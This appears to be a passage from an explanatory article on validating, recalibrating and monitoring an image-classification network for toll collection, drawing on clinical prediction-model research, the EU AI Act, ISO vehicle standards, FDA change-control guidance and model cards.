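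Calibration can get worse while a network still ranks cases as well as before. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. The data cover 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of that period, the model predicted an average risk of 5.6% when 4.1% of patients died. At the end, it predicted 7.6% when 2.8% died. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline. Someone monitoring only the AUC would have missed that the predicted risk had risen to nearly three times the actual death rate.

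To check calibration, the developers sort the labelled pictures by confidence, divide them into groups and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. If the two differ, a simple correction for a yes-or-no question such as "Is this a tanker?" is

ln(corrected odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(original odds)

The constant *a* raises or lowers all the probabilities, and the slope *b* makes them more or less extreme. The COVID-19 model had an average calibration slope of 0.50, so its predictions were much too extreme. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, a prediction of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 81% (odds of √19, or about 4.4, to 1).

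Fitting two numbers takes fewer labels than retraining a network, but the labels must come from the new context, and the developers need more pictures to check the result. The correction can't help the network tell tankers from other trucks, because it doesn't change how the network ranks the pictures.

Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smallest class for this kind of test. If 2% of trucks are tankers, a random sample needs about 5,000 pictures of trucks to include 100 tankers. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley recommends calculating the number for each model and setting instead of using a rule of thumb.

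### Running the network silently

A network that has passed these tests can next run beside the existing process without affecting any tolls. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) recommends this "silent mode" for hospitals. The hospital records the model's output and compares it with what turns out to be true. Running a network this way can reveal faults that a prepared set of test pictures would miss, such as a camera that sends pictures in a different size or a program that skips the brightness adjustment.

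The network and the sensors may make the same mistake, and checking only the vehicles on which they disagree would miss it. Suppose they disagree on 600 of the day's 10,000 vehicles. The operator could label all 600 and a random 400 of the other 9,400. If both are wrong on 4 of those 400, the estimate is 1% of 9,400, or 94 shared mistakes a day. The margin is wide, from roughly 25 to 240.

Youssef and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on the data from the silent period. This changes the network, so the developers must keep some of these pictures out of training to test the new version. Silent running can't show how people will react to the network's answers. A clerk who sees the network's suggestion may check the picture less carefully, which is a reason to keep checking a sample of tolls after the network goes live.

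### When to test again

Van Calster and colleagues write that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually an implicit one. The operator can make it explicit by requiring a new test after any new camera, change to the toll classes, software update, or retraining. Hodge and colleagues add that the plan should specify what to do when a monitor raises an alarm, including the immediate response. The toll operator's immediate response could be to return to the axle sensors until somebody finds the cause.

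Some changes happen without a noticeable event, so the operator should also label a small random sample regularly. Suppose the network's error rate is 12% and the operator checks 200 pictures a month, expecting 24 mistakes. If 34 or more mistakes trigger an alarm, chance alone would set it off about once in three and a half years. The alarm would almost certainly detect a doubling of the error rate within a month, but it would detect a rise from 12% to 15% in only about one month in four. Detecting smaller changes therefore requires larger samples or a running total over several months.

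In medicine, using a model can make its predictions wrong. If doctors successfully treat the patients it marks as high-risk, fewer of those patients fall ill, and the predictions look too high. Retesting such a model is difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment.

### One test elsewhere or a test at every site?

This plan assumes that the operator tests the network on its own road. In medicine, the usual final test before a model is used is external validation, in which researchers test it on new patients, often from other hospitals. Youssef and colleagues argue that every hospital should instead test a model on its own patients before installing it, and repeat the test periodically.

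They point out that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where hospitals will use the model. Companies then sell the model to hospitals with different patients, procedures and ways of recording data. Good results are especially unlikely to carry over when the inputs depend on how a hospital works as well as on the patient's body. If a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how. They note that the developer of a widely criticised model for detecting sepsis announced it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

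*From bedside to bench* defends the more traditional view that external validation is essential for any tool used outside the place where it was developed, but agrees that researchers must repeat it and that no tool is ever fully validated. In *Don't be misled*, la Roi-Teeuw, van Royen and colleagues are closer to Youssef's view, arguing that external validation is often neither sufficient nor necessary before a model is used, although some models need several external validations.

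Hardly anyone in this debate believes that one good result elsewhere is enough, so the disagreement is narrower than these statements suggest. Some months before Youssef's letter, Van Calster and colleagues observed that even good results at tens of sites couldn't guarantee success at the next one. They recommend both testing at many sites and testing locally before use.

Local testing alone can be slow. If a hospital sees 2,000 suitable patients a year and 1% have the disease, it takes five years to collect 100 cases. Results from other hospitals can't replace those cases, but they show how much the model's performance varies between hospitals and whether it is good enough to justify a local trial. Local tuning adds work, because each hospital then has its own version of the model to test. Youssef and colleagues argue for local testing in a two-page letter, without an experiment comparing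 it with testing elsewhere, so we don't know how much repeated local testing would improve care.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes matching the testing to the intended scope of use, which is a sensible compromise. A toll operator with one new motorway mainly needs a good test on that road. A company that sells the network to 50 operators needs results from many roads, and each customer still needs a local test.

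### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act imposes most of its testing duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components used in managing road traffic. The amended definition of a safety component in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* covers components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. A network that only sets tolls probably falls outside this definition. The same network could become high-risk, without any change to its weights, if the operator used it to keep tankers out of a tunnel.

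The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, its provider must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance to suit this purpose. The data must reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting, as far as the purpose requires. Organisations that use the system and control its inputs must ensure that those inputs are relevant and sufficiently representative. These duties resemble the test plan above, but the Act sets no general sample size or minimum accuracy.

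Under the AI Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If a system is already high-risk, an unplanned change to the purpose it was assessed for is a substantial modification and requires a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, discusses such changes separately from modifications that affect compliance with the other requirements. Whether moving a network to a second motorway changes its purpose depends on the conditions of use that the provider wrote down, so a vague description can make an untested move look permitted.

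These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. Because this exemption depends on the design, it's unclear whether moving an old, unaltered network to a new road would end it. The delay also gives standards bodies time to finish technical standards. Regulators will presume that a provider who follows the published standards complies with the corresponding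 duties, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

Networks inside vehicles come under different rules. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Act applies directly to motor vehicles only in limited ways and leaves AI requirements to vehicle legislation. Manufacturers also use international standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty electronics, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a camera system mistakes a white lorry for the sky. Under ISO 21448, developers test the dangerous situations they know about and search for ones they don't. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies these ideas to AI in road vehicles. A network on a gantry falls outside all three, though its developers could use the same methods.

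In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-based medical devices plan some changes in advance. Under its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, a plan should contain a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. The changes can differ between hospitals, so a maker could legally use a plan to do the local tuning that Youssef and colleagues favour. They should generally keep the device within its intended use, so a maker couldn't use a plan to turn a network for one disease into one for another. The guidance is not legally binding, but a maker must follow the terms of an authorised plan.

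### Model cards

People who download a pretrained network usually depend on what its developers wrote about it. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a standard format for this information, a short document called a model card. It describes the network's intended and out-of-scope uses, its training and test data, and its limitations. It also reports accuracy separately for relevant groups and conditions, such as types of camera or lighting.

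A good card for the truck network would name the gantry, the camera and the months when the pictures were taken, give the number of test pictures for each truck type, and list night and snow as untested. The operator of the second motorway could compare the card with its own description of the context to see which differences to test.

Many model cards leave out the parts that would help most with this. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share networks. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. The sections they most often left empty included evaluation, limitations and environmental impact. Developers write the cards themselves, so a completed section may still be inaccurate.
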